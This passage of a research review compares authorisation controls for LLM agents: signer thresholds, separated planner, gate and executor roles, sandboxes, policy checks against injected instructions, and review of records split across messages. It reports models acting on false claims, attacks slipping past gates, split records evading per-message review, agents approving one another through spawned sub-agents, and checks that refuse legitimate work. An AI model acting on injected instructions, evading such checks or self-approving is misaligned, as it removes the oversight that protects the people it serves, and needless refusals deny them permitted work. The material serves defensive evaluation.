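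The experiment used 7,440 model calls. Only two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, passed its validity checks. The table shows how often each model proposed the action when the claim was false and the attacker controlled zero, one or two signers.

| Rule | Cut | Claude: 0, 1, 2 signers | Nemotron: 0, 1, 2 signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signer | 1 | 0%, 40%, 40% | 50%, 66.7%, 73.3% |
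| Two required signers | 2 | 0%, 0%, 33.3% | 50%, 63.3%, 70% |
| Two of three | 2 | 0%, 0%, 3.3% | 40%, 46.7%, 73.3% |

Claude proposed nothing until the attacker controlled enough signers for a valid authorisation. Nemotron proposed the action in 40% to 50% of cases even when the attacker controlled no signers. The threshold therefore limits which authorisations an attacker can build, but not what a model proposes. If the hospital's agent behaved like Nemotron, the 2-of-3 rule would protect the money only if the payment service checked the signatures.

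Claude hardly ever acted under the 2-of-3 rule, so its low rate of acting on false claims is no evidence of good judgment. When the claim was false and two signers were compromised, it took the action in 3.3% of cases, which looks like the safest result for that number of compromised signers. It took the action in only 0.8% of cases when the claim was true. Zhu and colleagues call this share "true-state utilization" and say the agent may be less useful when it is low. The number of signatures alone can't explain why Claude acted so rarely, because the rule with two required signers also needs two signatures.

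A separate test of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with 960 calls over 80 tasks, gave a much cleaner result. When the claim was true, the model completed every task under all three rules. When the claim was false, it never acted below the cut and always acted at it. Models could enter this test only if they behaved as expected in a pilot, which Claude and Nemotron failed, so the result confirms that the mechanism can work but doesn't show how a typical model behaves. In another experiment, Llama chose the action for 98.3% of false claims that nobody had signed.

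Signed approvals can also make a model more likely to act without making it more accurate. In an earlier experiment with 24 tasks, adding a signed delegation of authority raised the rate at which Claude and Nemotron acted on false claims by 33 to 42 percentage points. The rate for true claims rose by a similar amount.

### Requests and completed actions

Zhu and colleagues also gave four models invalid authorisations for false claims, with 240 cases per model. A program outside the model checked each authorisation before the action could run.

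| Model | Requested the action | Action completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The program rejects every invalid authorisation and the agent can't bypass it, so the zeros in the last column were guaranteed and don't show that the models recognised the problem. A hospital that looked only at completed payments would miss the difference between Claude and Llama, which would matter if the check failed.

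After each of 257 refusals, the models received the true state of the record and could try again, and every time they chose a safe step. This suggests that a refusal should come with current facts, such as "the director has not approved this invoice", though the models no longer had to work out whether the claim was true.

### Security against usefulness

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured the overhead of such controls. The system has four roles. A planner drafts each action, and a gate outside the language model allows it, denies it or asks for approval. An executor checks the approval again before running the action, and an auditor reviews the log. As a last layer, a sandbox in the operating system limits which files a program can change.

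The benchmark contains 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks and 122 attempts to get a dangerous command past the gate. Five of those attempts could never have run, which leaves 117. Jing compared eight versions of the system with three language models that had only a written instruction to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. The models judged a separate sample of 150 cases five times each.

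| Protection | Attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate with text rules | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |
| Instruction to Claude Opus 5 | 89.8% | 3.3% |
| Instruction to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.9% | 0% |
| Instruction to GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 0% |

The strongest version permitted 9 of 117 attacks and refused 6 of 54 ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 5 failed to carry out only 1 of 30 ordinary tasks but let 53 of 59 attacks through. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap in security.

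The sandbox accounts for the drop from 30.8% to 7.7%, so separating the roles was not enough by itself. The sandbox also caused all six refusals. The gate had allowed these tasks, but the sandbox permitted changes in fewer folders. Together they act as a conjunctive rule, under which both must allow an action. The refusals came from the mismatch between their boundaries, whereas the earlier veto calculation assumed independent errors. Aligning the boundaries should prevent many of these refusals. With only 54 tasks, the true refusal rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 22%.

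Jing counted every request for approval as granted, as if the agent had approved it itself. This makes the models look worse than they might be with an attentive person present. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of its calls, and a person could have denied those requests. The same rule also understates the burden of approvals, because a task that waits for approval counts as completed. DeepSeek asked for confirmation in 62.7% of its calls on ordinary tasks, which would soon tire the hospital's finance officers.

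The 7.7% comes partly from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 (7.6%) of the 66 attacks that could test it took effect. The rates are close, but the model had not predicted that any of these five attacks would succeed. All the tests ran on one Windows computer.

The benchmark supports two protections that approval systems such as EP-QUORUM and EffectMatch use. Rechecking a file just before it ran raised the block rate for tampering and credential attacks from 61.3% to 90.3% across 31 cases. Making each approval valid only once raised the block rate for attempts to reuse an approval from 77.8% to 100%.

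It also exposed a programming error that made the system always refuse two kinds of legitimate request. The error had looked like strictness, and it would have improved the system's score if only violations had been counted.

### Blocking one action can change the whole task

Blocking one of an agent's actions can improve or harm the rest of its work, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having a program outside the model block the forbidden action in tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads.

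| Model | Forbidden actions, without and with the check | Tasks the benchmark passed, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 and 0 of 24 | 9 and 21 of 24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20 and 0 of 32 | 15 and 6 of 32 |

Sonnet improved because blocking an unauthorised side effect, such as forwarding a private email, turned some failures into passes. The benchmark fails any task in which the agent causes such a side effect. The number of tasks with exactly the required tool call stayed at 5 of 24, so the improvement does not show that Sonnet did more of the required work.

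Qwen completed fewer tasks with the check in place, so a hospital that changes the model behind its agent should measure usefulness again, even if the policies stay the same. In a later test with new tasks, Qwen carried out the forbidden action in only one of 32 runs without the check, too rarely to measure how well the check prevents it.

Adding another check can also have large drawbacks when policies change during a task. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways to handle an updated policy in 240 cases, 120 of which included an action that the new policy authorised.

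| Method | Wrong actions | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Use the old policy | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Read the current policy before proposing | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Read it, then check the version before acting | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

The final check blocked one wrong action and 37 correct ones. That might be acceptable for sending patient data but not for ordering office furniture. In a related test, agents got one chance to correct outdated proposals that had failed the check, and none of the 120 authorised actions went through. The hospital's agent should read the current policy before it drafts a payment, rather than rely on correcting a refused one.

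### When every separate check permits

Even a unanimous decision can be wrong if each reviewer sees only part of the information. Zhang and colleagues divided protected records among several messages so that no message contained a complete record. A later agent could combine the parts and propose sending the complete record. The researchers applied two kinds of review to the same 480 forbidden proposals.

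Reviewing each message separately let 413 through. Reviewing all the messages together let none through, and both methods completed 459 of 480 authorised actions.

If each of the hospital's offices examined a different attachment, they could all permit a payment whose attachments together reveal who receives dialysis, and a conjunctive rule would let it through. To prevent this, at least one office has to examine everything the supplier will receive.

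The records in this experiment were divided on purpose. When models wrote the messages themselves from assigned parts, a forbidden record got past the separate checks in only 3 of 60 cases, all with the same model assembling the parts. The failure is possible, but the experiment doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary work.

Combined review can fail too. When 15 agents each held part of a record, the system failed to identify the complete record in 19 of 168 cases, although it had all the parts. It treated these cases as if no rule applied and allowed the forbidden actions. If the system had failed closed, blocking actions when it found no applicable rule, it would have stopped them, along with any authorised actions it couldn't identify.

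### How many principals must act together?

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measure the authority that a system gives its principals (human users and AI agents). They start from an outcome, such as a deleted file, and find the smallest groups of principals that could cause it.

Suppose the outcome is a €40,000 payment to the dialysis contractor. If the agent has no payment tool and nobody else can pay, no group can bring it about. If the agent can pay alone, the smallest group that can do so has one member. That group has two members if the finance director must approve, and three under a 2-of-3 rule, because the agent needs approval from two officers.

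Let *m*(*x*) be the size of the smallest group for outcome *x*, and *N* the number of outcomes that the system can bring about at all. The measure, called Authority Separation, is the average

Σ *m*(*x*) / *N*

The tests covered 599 outcomes in 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. When Codex has to ask the user for approval, it can produce 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user, so these outcomes require an average of (318 + 2 × 279) / 597, or about 1.47, parties.

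| Configuration | Possible outcomes, of 599 | Average number of principals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, approval by the user | 597 | 1.47 |
| Codex, approval by a model | 597 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 552 | 2.84 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.01 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | 552 | 1.99 |

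A mode's name is a poor guide to what it prevents. Codex's Full Access mode adds only two possible outcomes, but the agent no longer needs anyone else to reach the other 279. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks ordinary file editing, yet it scores the same as Build because the agent can reach the same outcomes with other tools. Gemini CLI's Plan mode is much stricter, leaving only 76 outcomes possible.

The average also has limits. Gemini CLI's Yolo mode asks the user about only seven outcomes, while Default requires the user to confirm 473, yet Yolo with model review has the higher average. Chen and colleagues count each reviewer as one principal, however independent or careful it is. They also give every outcome the same weight and measure what is possible, not how often it happens. If they missed an easier route to some outcome, the configuration's true average would be lower.

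### Agents that approve one another

Adding agents does not necessarily add checks. In Codex, an agent can start further agents with the same permissions, and each can bring about the same 318 outcomes without the others' consent. Chen and colleagues call this replication, as opposed to separation, where another principal's consent becomes necessary. The model that approves actions in Codex could also bring about 134 of these outcomes without the main agent.

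Jing quotes a warning from the company Kovrr that separation of duties works because people cannot approve their own requests, whereas agents can do so by routing requests through one another. If the hospital's purchasing agent starts a sub-agent that approves the payment, the log shows two identities for a single decision-maker. Jing's experiments exclude collusion between agents, so the warning remains untested. Even so, the hospital's ban on approving one's own proposals should extend to any agent that the purchasing agent started or can instruct.

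### Which combining rules do the tests cover?

Only Zhu and colleagues compare approval rules on similar tasks, requiring one signer, two signers, or any two of three. Their signers all vouch for the same claim, so the results don't cover cases where approvers judge different questions. Jing tests a setup in which a fixed gate and a sandbox must both permit an action, and Zhang and colleagues test how well a system enforces an existing permission. Chen and colleagues count required approvals but don't measure whether the approvers decide well.

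None of these experiments compares deny-overrides with permit-overrides or first-applicable. They also don't test a department's exception to a higher policy, an emergency override, or a conflict between two organisations' policies. The evidence on all of these is still mainly proofs, specifications and worked examples.

The tests also lacked human approvers. The signers in the threshold experiments were simulated, Chen and colleagues supplied the approval decisions themselves, and Jing assumed that every request succeeded. The overhead measurements therefore exclude the hours that the hospital's officers would spend on approvals, and the security results exclude the bad payments they would approve by mistake.
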